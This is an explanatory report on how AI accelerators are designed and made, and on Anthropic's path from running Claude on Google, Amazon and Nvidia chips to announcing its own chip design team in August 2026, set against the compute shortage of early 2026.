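# Anthropic's in-house chip design team for Claude

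## How an AI chip is designed and made

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, confirmed on 5 August 2026 that it is building a team to design its own AI chips. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*, a spokesperson told Business Insider that the company would design hardware and models together, and that hardware from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Nvidia and AMD would remain central to its growth. Claude currently runs on those suppliers' chips. Anthropic is at the start of a long process, since a new chip takes years to reach a data centre and involves several other firms.

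### What an accelerator does

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Running it consists mostly of multiplying tables of weights by tables of numbers that represent text. An AI accelerator is a chip that does this matrix arithmetic quickly. Nvidia and AMD sell general-purpose accelerators, known as GPUs, to any buyer. Google and Amazon designed custom accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, around their own workloads.

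Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU, is one example of an AI chip. The figures here come from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Ironwood's arithmetic units sit in square grids of 256 by 256 cells. Each cell multiplies a weight by the inputs that stream past and adds the product to a running total, which moves on to the next cell. The chip can do 4,614 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A small, very fast on-chip memory holds the data in use. Most of the weights are stored in 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies beside the processor that deliver 7.37 terabytes a second. Large models do not fit on a single chip, so links join up to 9,216 Ironwood chips into one machine.

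Training and inference load these parts differently. Training sets the model's weights. The chip processes a great many tokens (words or fragments of words) at once and uses each weight many times after fetching it, so arithmetic is usually the limit. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers, and *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides it into two phases. In prefill, the model takes in the whole prompt at once, much as in training. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Memory is the limit in decode because, for every token, the chip has to read weights from memory again, along with the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for everything in the conversation so far.

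By a rough calculation, Ironwood can do about 626 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (4,614 trillion operations per second divided by 7.37 trillion bytes per second). Generating a single answer takes only about two operations for each one-byte weight, a multiplication and an addition, so the limit would leave the chip's arithmetic units idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators avoid much of this idle time by serving hundreds of requests in a batch, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. But each conversation has its own key-value cache, which the chip must still read separately.

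The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth has been widening for years. Ma and Patterson point out that between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The price of HBM per gigabyte also rose by about a third from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary server memory became much less expensive until the shortages of 2026. Two start-ups, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid external memory by filling very large chips with on-chip memory, but language models soon outgrew it and both companies had to add external memory. Moving data also takes orders of magnitude more energy than computing does, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

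During decode, chips that share a model exchange small messages for every token, so the delay of each message matters more than the amount of data a link can carry. Designers of training supercomputers had mostly tried to increase the amount of data.

A company that spends heavily on answering users therefore has a reason to want a chip for inference alone, with less silicon for arithmetic and more attention to memory. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) judged that Anthropic's chip would probably be of this type, but this was the outlet's inference and was not in the August statement.

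### From architecture to volume production

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, splits the making of a chip into thirteen stages. In practice the stages overlap, and a problem in a late stage often sends engineers back to an early one.

Chip design begins with architecture. Engineers set targets for speed, power and silicon area, then decide how many arithmetic units and how much on-chip memory the chip will have, and how wide its path to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should be. They simulate many combinations before dividing the area among the blocks. A bad choice at this stage is hard to fix later because the rest of the design depends on it.

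Logic design comes next. Engineers write code, nearly always in a language called SystemVerilog, that specifies what every register in the chip holds and what happens on each tick of the clock. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, put the stretch from this code to the finished design at 12 to 24 months on recent process nodes. (A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology; "3 nm" is a label and measures nothing on the chip.)

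Most of that time goes into verification, checking before manufacture that the design meets its specification. The standard method is simulation. Engineers write a reference model of the correct behaviour, feed it and the design millions of random but legal inputs, and compare the results. For critical parts they also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, such as that a signal never stays on for more than three clock cycles. Formal tools cannot handle a whole accelerator, so engineers use both methods. Teams also load the design onto emulators, large arrays of reprogrammable chips that imitate it about a thousand times faster than software can. A flagship AI chip needs 6 to 12 months of continuous emulation.

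Kundojjala and colleagues put verification at 8 to 15 months, or about 65 percent of design time. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey whose respondents included 320 people working on chip projects, put the share at roughly half. The two figures come from different mixes of projects, but in both, verification is the largest part of design time. Once the tests have covered everything the team meant to cover, managers freeze the logic, and after that even a bug fix needs formal approval.

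Physical design turns the code into a layout and takes 4 to 7 months. Software first translates the code into logic gates, using ready-made cells from the foundry (the company that manufactures the chip) or another supplier. Engineers then assign an area to each block, place the cells and wire them together through as many as 19 layers of metal. Placement and wiring alone take two to three months, because a signal that arrives a fraction of a nanosecond late can force the engineers to rearrange a whole region. Before the design goes to the foundry, it must also meet the foundry's manufacturing rules, which number more than 25,000 at 3 nm.

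Tape-out is when the finished file goes to the foundry; the name dates from the days of magnetic tape. The foundry makes a set of masks, the plates through which light prints each layer, and runs silicon wafers through thousands of steps. Wong and colleagues put the time to first silicon at 8 to 12 weeks in one passage and the wafer stage at three to four months in another, so two to four months is a reasonable estimate. Customers can pay the foundry for priority.

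The dies then have to be packaged. A lithography machine can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. A large accelerator needs more silicon than that, so the foundry or a packaging firm mounts several dies side by side on a common base, with the HBM stacks next to them. Capacity for this advanced packaging is limited, so customers have to reserve it early, as they do for wafers and memory.

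Engineers call the first version of the silicon A0. They power it up, measure its signals and run the software they had prepared on the emulators. They work around some bugs by changing that software, but others need new silicon. A small correction, which turns A0 into A1, typically changes only the metal wiring. A large one, which produces B0, takes the team back through logic design, verification and layout, and usually requires a complete new set of masks.

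Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that an error of this kind delays the product by 6 to 12 months. SemiAnalysis's account of Intel's revisions suggests that new masks, wafers and packaging take up only a few months of that. Much of the rest is spent finding the fault and verifying the fix. In an extreme case, Intel had made twelve versions of its Sapphire Rapids server processor and still had not cleared it for volume shipment.

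Only 5 percent of the chip designers surveyed by Siemens EDA in 2026 said their first silicon succeeded, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, which drew on the 2024 survey, reports that the success rate had fallen especially sharply among companies that used to buy their chips and now design them. Anthropic is about to join that group. Survey answers cannot predict how one well-funded team will do, but a schedule with no time for a second version would be risky.

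Once a version is good enough, the foundry raises output. Test machines check every chip, and some chips run hot for 72 to 168 hours, which weeds out those that would have failed early in service. Manufacturers can often rescue a chip with a faulty core by switching that core off.

OpenAI's first chip, an inference accelerator named Jalapeño, shows how long the stages take together, though the figure depends on the starting point. OpenAI (2026) gave nine months from initial design to tape-out and credited its own models with part of the speed. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, counted about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. By late August 2026, the engineers had worked with manufactured chips for three months, and a second version, B0, was in the foundry. Volume production will increase gradually over 2027, with most of the output late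 in the year. The programme will therefore have taken more than three years from the first hires to large numbers of chips, a pace that both OpenAI and its reviewers consider exceptionally fast. At the same pace, a team that started in August 2026 would tape out around the end of 2027.

### Who does what, and what "in-house" can mean

No company does all of this alone. The company that wants the chip sets the requirements and normally has the most say in the architecture. It may then hire a design partner, such as Broadcom, Marvell, Alchip or GUC, to turn the architecture into a design a foundry can make. These firms run several projects at once and hold the necessary software licences for their clients.

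Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA together have more than 85 percent of the market for this software, known as electronic design automation (EDA). Chip designers also license finished circuit blocks, such as processor cores from Arm and the Synopsys circuits that connect a chip to its memory or to a host computer. According to Wong and colleagues, only 20 to 30 percent of the logic in most modern designs is new, and the rest is licensed or reused. Designing a standard connection from scratch would occupy a specialist team without giving users a noticeable benefit.

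Foundries such as TSMC and Samsung manufacture the wafers, but they influence the design much earlier through a confidential design kit, which contains the rules and electrical models of a process node. Their most important customers, including Apple, Nvidia and AMD, see early versions of the kit three or more years before production and can press for changes, while ordinary customers accept the rules as they are. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the memory. Packaging and test companies come next, followed by makers of boards and racks.

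"In-house" therefore covers a wide range. At one end, a company designs the architecture and pays a partner to do nearly everything after that. At the other end, Nvidia, AMD and Apple do everything except the manufacturing; Apple employs more than 8,000 chip designers. The large custom chips fall in between. Broadcom has long been Google's partner on the TPU, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops Trainium with support from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to the chip data methodology of Epoch AI, a research group. OpenAI designed the Jalapeño accelerator, Broadcom handled the silicon implementation and networking, and Celestica contributed boards and racks.

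Anthropic's job advertisements suggest how it planned to divide chip work with outside firms. In *Technical Program Manager, Silicon*, Anthropic wrote that it had decided to take "design authority" over its hardware. It also called the work "a partner-heavy program by design", with outside firms for design services, circuit blocks, manufacture, packaging and test. A second listing, from Anthropic (2026), sought silicon engineers in eight fields, from logic design to packaging. They would write the specification for the arithmetic circuits, among other tasks, and hand releases "to an ASIC partner on a fixed cadence" (an ASIC is a custom chip). They would also run quick trial layouts of critical blocks themselves, so that the architects learn early how much area and power a feature needs.

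That involves much more than giving Broadcom a list of requirements, though much less than what Nvidia does. The plan comes from recruitment notices, and the same listing leaves open what Anthropic will build, buy or license. Anthropic's plans also extend beyond the chip, as its notice for a hardware systems manager describes custom boards, racks, interconnect, power and cooling.

### The software a new chip needs

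An accelerator is useless without software. A compiler translates the description of a model into the chip's instructions and plans where to store each piece of data. For the operations that take up most of the time, engineers write small programs called kernels. Each kernel is tuned to do one thing, such as a matrix multiplication, as fast as the hardware allows. Communication libraries move data between chips. One common operation is the "all-reduce", which combines partial results from all the chips and sends the total to each of them.

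Kernels are laborious to write because their speed depends on details of the hardware. For example, if a grid is 256 cells wide and a matrix has 257 columns, a naive kernel would need a second pass for the last column, during which nearly the whole grid would be idle. A good kernel avoids this waste and fetches the next data while the grid is still processing the current data. Engineers have to repeat this work for each important operation, number format and range of matrix sizes, and a model with a new kind of layer needs new kernels.

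This is why the software often takes longer than the chip. Programmers can and must start on emulators months before silicon arrives. An emulator runs at around 50 megahertz, which is fast enough to find errors but much too slow to serve a large model at realistic speed, so programmers need real chips for the final tuning. After the chip's design is finished, they still have to adapt the software to every new model for as long as the chip is in use. Even Nvidia, with its long experience, may have this problem. Its Rubin GPU reached tape-out a month before Jalapeño, and Shan and colleagues took Nvidia's reluctance to let them publish tests of it as a sign that the software was still immature.

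Jalapeño is a counter-example, at least so far. OpenAI's team had no existing software for the chip, and its kernels, some about 3,000 lines long, resemble hand-written machine code. Yet three months after the chips arrived, they were running several large open models, and OpenAI's coding model, Codex, was doing a growing share of the kernel work. Throughput at some settings more than doubled in less than two weeks on the same hardware, which suggests how much a chip's speed depends on software. The evidence is limited because OpenAI supplied the figures, the reviewers watched only some of the runs in the laboratory, and the tests used single exchanges of a fixed length, which are easier to tune for than the long, many-step sessions of real users.

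Anthropic has already recruited engineers to write and optimise kernels for Google's chips, as its job notice *TPU Kernel Engineer* shows. In another notice, Anthropic noted that TPUs, Trainium chips and GPUs each have their own software stack and ways of failing. The suppliers of those chips provide the lower layers of the software, but for its own chip Anthropic would have to write those layers or pay someone who can.

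## From 2023 to March 2026, Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips

Anthropic's engineers had years of practice in this low-level work before the company planned a chip. They had written and tuned software for Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and had advised Amazon on later versions of Trainium. Anthropic learned from this work what Claude needs from a chip and how much engineering time each extra type of chip takes.

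### How Claude came to run on three kinds of chip

Anthropic used Google's chips early on. Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic in late 2022 and was its preferred cloud provider in 2023 and 2024, according to SemiAnalysis's *Amazon’s AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025). Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in a May 2026 interview that the company's first TPUs were probably third-generation. He said people had asked whether it was crazy not to use GPUs like everyone else. The interview appears in Korean in valley.town's *Compute 파워가 전부다*. Rao only joined in 2024, so his account is second-hand.

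*Inside Amazon's stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Anthropic's contact with Amazon's chip designers at Annapurna Labs began in 2022. Annapurna usually asks customers what they want to build, but Gadi Hutt, its director of customer engineering, said that Anthropic's team just wanted the chip and came back with a full report of tests from a single weekend. Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, had tried to run a few small neural networks and found that some basic functions did not work. The team also found a flaw in the compiler that was slowing the chip down, according to Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon's big AI investment* (2025).

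In September 2023 Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic, with the option to raise that to $4 billion. In March 2024 Anthropic committed to using Trainium and Inferentia, Amazon's separate line of inference chips. In November 2024 Amazon added another $4 billion, and Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner. Two people familiar with the matter told Semafor that the chip agreement was separate from the investment, but the dates are close enough together that the money may still have influenced the agreement.

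According to SemiAnalysis, Amazon had used its first-generation chips mainly for simpler models, such as credit card fraud detection, and for some of Anthropic's inference. Anthropic had trained its earlier Claude models on TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and with Trainium2 it began to move training to Amazon's chips too. In December 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 3.5 ran 60 percent faster on Trainium2 than a baseline. This is evidence that the tuning worked, but it doesn't show how Trainium2 compares with other chips.

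Spreading the work was also a financial policy. When Rao arrived, he pushed Anthropic to make deals with several chip and cloud suppliers, as Muppidi, Pau and Weinberg reported in The Information. A company with several suppliers suffers less from a shortage at any one of them. Anthropic says it also spreads the work so that it can match each job to the chip best suited to it.

### Trainium and Ironwood

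Trainium2 is less powerful than Google's Ironwood. The table compares the Ironwood figures from the previous section with those AWS publishes for the first two generations of Trainium. "Operations per byte" is arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth.

| | First Trainium | Trainium2 | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 191 | 1,299 | 4,614 |
| HBM capacity (gigabytes) | 32 | 96 | 192 |
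| HBM bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 0.8 | 2.9 | 7.37 |
| Operations per byte | 239 | 448 | 626 |
| Most chips in one linked system | 16 | 64 | 9,216 |

Ironwood does about 3.6 times as much arithmetic as Trainium2 but reads memory only about 2.5 times as fast. Trainium2 therefore has more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed, which suits the decode phase of inference.

The chips also connect differently. A Trainium2 server holds 16 chips in a "2D torus", a grid whose edges wrap round, with links that carry 1 terabyte a second, according to AWS. Each chip links directly only to its neighbours, so a message may need four hops in a four-by-four grid. Four servers make up an UltraServer of 64 chips, which does 83.2 petaflops by AWS's figures (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). A full Ironwood system does about 42,500 petaflops, roughly 500 times as much. Amazon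 can also train a model on many thousands of chips across many UltraServers, but most of the traffic then has to cross the data-centre network. Ontiveros and colleagues considered Amazon's network slower than the best alternatives, though improving.

Trainium3 narrows the gap with Nvidia. The larger of its two systems links 144 chips and does 362.5 petaflops on 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a system of 72 GPUs, does 360. A single Trainium3 therefore does about 2.5 petaflops, nearly twice as much as Trainium2 and half as much as Nvidia's chip. But on 4-bit numbers, which save memory and can be accurate enough for inference, the Nvidia system does 1,080 petaflops, while Trainium3 is no faster than at 8 bits. Anthropic did not expect large amounts of Trainium3 capacity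 until later in 2026, so up to March 2026 its Amazon capacity was mostly Trainium2.

### Project Rainier and the October 2025 TPU agreement

Project Rainier is a cluster of Trainium2 chips that Amazon built for Anthropic. In April 2025 it was still being planned. According to Goldman, it would have hundreds of thousands of chips and more than five times the computing power used for the leading models at the time. Hutt told Semafor that a cluster of this size would need several buildings, connected by fast fibre so that one training run could use all of them. Semafor found this puzzling because distance adds delay, and Annapurna's engineers otherwise work to shorten every connection.

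By September 2025, AWS was finishing construction of three campuses for Anthropic, totaling more than 1.3 gigawatts. Ontiveros and colleagues, who track such sites by satellite, did not think the campuses were earning meaningful revenue yet, and reported problems assembling the Trainium systems. They expected the largest campus to hold just under a million Trainium2 chips.

In 2026 Amazon gave a lower figure for Rainier, nearly half a million chips, and said the cluster had been the world's largest at launch. By then Anthropic was training and serving Claude on it. The lower figure is safer because it comes from the owner and describes a running cluster, while the higher one was a forecast for a whole campus. Half a million chips would fill about 7,800 UltraServers. Using SemiAnalysis's estimate of roughly 500 watts per chip, the chips alone would draw a quarter of a gigawatt. When Amazon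 announced Trainium2 in 2023, it spoke of clusters of up to 100,000 chips, according to AnandTech's *Amazon's Trainium2 AI Accelerator Features 96 GB of HBM, Quadruples Training Performance*.

Anthropic expanded its use of Google's chips at almost the same time. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to one million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity expected to start up in 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* valued the expansion at tens of billions of dollars. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* describes the million as a total over the life of the deal. Thomas Kurian, head of Google Cloud, named Ironwood as part of the range on offer, but the announcement did not say how many of the chips would be Ironwood.

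In the same announcement, Anthropic called Amazon its primary training partner. A month earlier, SemiAnalysis believed that Google's chips handled most of Claude's inference. If both were right, Anthropic in late 2025 trained Claude mainly on Trainium and ran inference mainly on TPUs, with Nvidia's GPUs as the third platform. The split was never strict, since Amazon's new sites were also meant to take over some of the inference.

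### Anthropic's part in the design of Trainium

A new AI chip takes 18 to 36 months to deliver, Annapurna's co-founder Nafea Bshara told Goldman, so its designers must guess two or three years ahead what models will need. Bshara addressed this by working with the companies that build the most advanced models, and he called Anthropic by far the best of them.

Anthropic's engineers tune Claude for the current chip and report what slows it down. A record of a training run can show, for example, that the arithmetic units often wait for memory, or that messages between chips arrive late. The two teams also discuss the architecture of the next chip, and Annapurna can use such findings to decide how to divide the silicon. Amazon says that the engineers are in touch almost daily about both chips, and that feedback from Claude's training shapes the next generation. Brown had described the exchanges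 in similar words a year earlier. Neither company named a feature of Trainium that exists because Anthropic asked for it, so their statements are weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence than of close contact.

Anthropic also wanted to program the chips at the lowest level, using their instruction sets, the basic commands a processor can carry out. Programmers who know a chip's instruction set can control exactly when it moves data and when it computes, while others have to leave that to the compiler. Nvidia tries to hide its GPUs' instruction set from competitors. Anthropic hired engineers who could reverse engineer it, and Brown told Semafor that doing this against a supplier's resistance was "really annoying". Amazon agreed to open Trainium2's instruction set, which Brown called a key benefit of the switch.

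This gave Anthropic more control without requiring it to design anything, but the company still depended on what a supplier chose to reveal and on the features the supplier had already built.

### The case that Trainium was becoming Anthropic's chip

In September 2025 Ontiveros and colleagues went further than either company, writing that Trainium2 was "converging toward an Anthropic custom-silicon program". They expected Anthropic to soon use more of the chips than Amazon and to be the only large outside user. They also wrote that Anthropic took part in all design decisions, and so was in effect using Annapurna as a design partner.

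Their technical argument concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. The model has to write many attempts before each adjustment, so much of the work is decode, which depends on memory bandwidth. Ontiveros and colleagues thought Anthropic was expanding reinforcement learning more aggressively than any other AI company, so it would care more about bandwidth per dollar than arithmetic per dollar.

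Nvidia's GB200 does about 3.7 times as many 16-bit operations a second as Trainium2 (2,500 trillion against 667 trillion) but has only about 2.8 times its memory bandwidth (8 terabytes a second against 2.9). If a Trainium2, with its share of servers, power and upkeep, costs 30 percent as much as a GB200, a dollar spent on it buys about 20 percent more bandwidth and 11 percent less arithmetic. Trainium2 would be worse on both measures if it cost more than 36 percent as much as a GB200, and better on both if it cost less than 27 percent. In Ontiveros and colleagues' cost model, Nvidia was well ahead on the cost of training arithmetic, and Trainium2 was "highly competitive" on the cost of bandwidth and of generated tokens. Those results fit a cost between 27 and 36 percent, or close to it, so a moderate cut in Nvidia's prices could remove Trainium2's advantage in bandwidth per dollar.

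The argument explains well why Anthropic bought Trainium2, but it explains less well who shaped the chip. Amazon unveiled Trainium2 in 2023 with the 96 gigabytes of HBM it still has. With lead times of 18 to 36 months, Annapurna must have settled the basic design by 2022 or early 2023, when Anthropic was a small company that had tested an earlier chip over a weekend. Trainium2's balance of bandwidth and arithmetic probably suited Anthropic mostly by chance. Anthropic could have had much more influence on Trainium3 and its successors, and on how the chips connect. Ontiveros and colleagues believed that Anthropic was heavily involved in one such change, which replaced the grid with a new server rack whose switches link every chip to every other. Small messages then need fewer hops, which helps decode.

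Anthropic's use of TPUs for inference is also hard to explain by bandwidth per dollar alone. Decode makes up an even larger share of inference than of reinforcement learning, so a buyer who looked only at bandwidth per dollar would have put inference on Trainium2 first. SemiAnalysis itself called the TPU the world's best inference system. Anthropic must also have weighed software, the links between chips and the capacity each supplier could deliver.

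Anthropic is no longer the only large outside customer for Trainium. OpenAI has since committed to renting large amounts of Trainium capacity, according to Perloff's *Amazon’s Nvidia Alternative Starts Winning Over AI Developers*. Apple, Databricks and others were already trying Trainium2 in December 2024, according to Constellation Research's *AWS scales up Trainium2 with UltraServer, touts Apple, Anthropic as customers*. Futurum Group's *Is Anthropic’s $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain* still calls Anthropic a co-development partner whose needs steer the Trainium roadmap, but that judgement repeats Amazon's own description of daily contact, so it is not independent support.

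Anthropic was thus Trainium's most important customer and had an unusually strong influence on its future. But Amazon still owned the design, decided what went into it and could sell the result to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic therefore lacked the "design authority" that its later job advertisements mention.

### What each extra type of chip costs

Brown told Semafor in early 2025 that Anthropic was the only AI lab designing for more than one chip, "because it's a huge cost to do that". A kernel tuned for one company's chip is of little use on another's, so engineers have to write every important operation several times.

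The same model can also give slightly different results on different chips. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds numbers changes the last digits of the sum. That order depends on the size of the chip's arithmetic grid and on how engineers have split the model between chips. The difference is usually harmless, but when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

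This makes testing hard. Correct programs may give different answers on different chips, so engineers have to check that the answers are equally good on average, and random variation can hide a small real fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes a "strict equivalence standard" under which users should get the same quality whichever chip serves them. Anthropic therefore has to validate any infrastructure change on every platform and in every configuration.

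The postmortem explains how that validation failed in August and early September 2025, when three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. One bug was unrelated to the type of chip. From 5 August, the system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how the system spread its load raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first, so the affected users got bad answers repeatedly.

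The second bug affected only TPU servers. On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug was also specific to TPUs and took much longer to understand. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next token as a 16-bit number. The TPU's vector processor natively uses 32-bit numbers, so Google's compiler, XLA, converts some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different steps of one calculation could then give different tokens the highest probability.

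For example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.413. The 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, so it stores this as about 0.4121. If one step finds the maximum in 32 bits and the next discards every 16-bit value below 0.413, it also discards the most likely token.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. On TPUs, some combinations of batch size and model setup could make this method pick entirely the wrong tokens. The fault could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether a debugging tool was on. The same code gave correct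 results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It switched to an exact method and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also worked with Google's compiler team to fix the error, which was in Google's software.

Anthropic's usual tests had missed the three bugs. Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so scores on standard tests barely changed, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and planned to run them continuously on the systems serving users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) noted that outside engineers blamed the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms.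 That explanation fits the two TPU faults, but the routing error could have happened on a single type of chip, although the overlap of all three bugs made each harder to find.

With its own chip, Anthropic could fix a compiler fault without waiting for Google, but it would have one more platform to test. The chip's compiler would also be new, and so less tested than Google's, which had a fault that years of use by other customers had not exposed.

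### Assigning work to chips

Anthropic benefits fully from having several chip suppliers only if it can move work between them. Its share-offering prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" for this, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The software decides which workloads run on which chips across the various clouds, and covers Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and, by the time of the filing, AMD's. Anthropic wrote that the software took "years of significant investment to build", lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier.

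According to the summary of Rao's interview in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic writes its own compilers and orchestration layer, and uses the three main platforms interchangeably for developing models, internal work and serving customers. It also matches each generation of chip to the jobs that suit it. For instance, an older chip with little memory might still run a small model well, while a long training run needs a large, tightly linked system.

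The chips are not fully interchangeable, because a job can move only to a chip for which engineers have already written and tested the software. Semafor expected that training on Trainium would make Claude run most efficiently on Amazon's chips, and so tie Anthropic's customers to AWS. Anthropic can avoid this by choosing layer sizes and number formats that work reasonably well on all the chips, but then it cannot fit a model closely to any one of them.

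The orchestration layer would still make it less risky for Anthropic to introduce its own chip. A company that uses one type of hardware has to move everything to a new chip or run two systems. Anthropic could start by using its chips for one narrow job, such as decode for a single popular model, and send the work back to TPUs or Trainium if the new chips failed.

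## From April to August 2026, first reports and Anthropic's confirmation

Being able to move Claude between suppliers' chips helps only if one of the suppliers has chips to spare. In early 2026 Anthropic did not have enough total capacity, and the first report that it might design its own chip appeared during that shortage.

### The shortage of early 2026

When Anthropic (2026) announced a new agreement for TPUs on 6 April, it put its run-rate revenue at more than $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Run-rate revenue is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a full year. More than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February. Stock News' *Custom Silicon Surge in AI Inference Era* gives run rates of $47 billion by May and over $65 billion by the end of July.

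OpenAI has argued internally that the $30 billion was about $8 billion too high, according to VentureBeat. The dispute is over whether Anthropic should count the cloud companies' share of sales made through AWS and Google Cloud. It matters little for the chip shortage, because the need for chips depends on how much customers use Claude.

On 6 May Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year and had seen 80-fold, and "that is the reason we have had difficulties with compute". The 80-fold figure is annualised from the first quarter, when growth was roughly threefold. Tenfold annual growth would have meant about 1.8-fold growth in that quarter. Demand at the end of March was therefore roughly 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for, not the eight times suggested by a caption in VentureBeat's article. That was still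 a large gap to close at short notice, since most of the capacity Anthropic had ordered would not arrive until late 2026 or 2027.

Customers noticed the shortage through outages and usage limits. On 26 March Anthropic tightened session limits for free, Pro and Max users at busy times, and one of its engineers estimated that about 7 percent of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026) points out that days earlier the company had offered users double usage outside the hours of 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Both measures moved work away from the busiest hours, as an operator would if its chips were fully used in the morning and partly idle at night.

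The outages had been frequent since mid-February. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* cites Wall Street Journal figures showing that the interface other companies' software uses to access Claude was available 98.95 percent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April. That is about 23 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99 percent availability usual among established cloud providers. David Hsu, the founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because of the interruptions.

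As a second measure, Ookla, which owns the complaints site Downdetector, counted the days on which an AI app drew more than ten times its median number of complaints. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that four major apps had 51 such days in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier, and that 39 of the 51 were Claude's. This measure probably exaggerates Claude's problems somewhat, because an app that is gaining users quickly will pass that threshold more easily.

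Many users also complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and some users and competitors blamed a lack of chips. The evidence for that explanation is much weaker. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that in early March Anthropic had lowered the default "effort" of its main model, which saves compute by processing fewer tokens per request. But Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code, said Anthropic made the change because users found that Claude consumed too many tokens, and a spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to meet demand. On 23 April the company published an engineering account in which it attributed the problems to three of its own mistakes, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's internal tests had missed them for weeks.

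Better evidence comes from two of Anthropic's own announcements. In April, when it signed a new agreement with Amazon, Anthropic wrote that its growth had put "an inevitable strain on our infrastructure" and had harmed reliability and performance, especially at peak hours. On 6 May it rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which gave it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for paying users and dropped the peak-hour reduction for its Pro and Max plans. It credited the new capacity for these changes, so the limits had been a way of rationing chips.

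Renting more GPUs was also becoming expensive. An hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 in April, 48 percent more than two months before.

### The April report and the first known hire

On 9 April, three days after the TPU agreement, Reuters published the first report of a possible Anthropic chip. Cherney and Seetharaman (2026), in *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say*, relied on three unnamed people, two with knowledge of the matter and one briefed on the plans. These sources said Anthropic was exploring the idea, the plans were at an early stage, and the company might still decide only to buy chips. One of them added that Anthropic had not committed to a specific design or formed a dedicated team. Anthropic declined to comment.

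Reuters presented the idea as a response to the shortage, but a chip that was only an idea in April 2026 could not help customers that spring, and it might not do much about a later shortage either. Anthropic's chip would need advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging, which its chip suppliers are already competing for. It would increase the total supply of chips only if Anthropic obtained production capacity that those suppliers would otherwise have left unused. A more plausible benefit is getting more answers from each scarce wafer.

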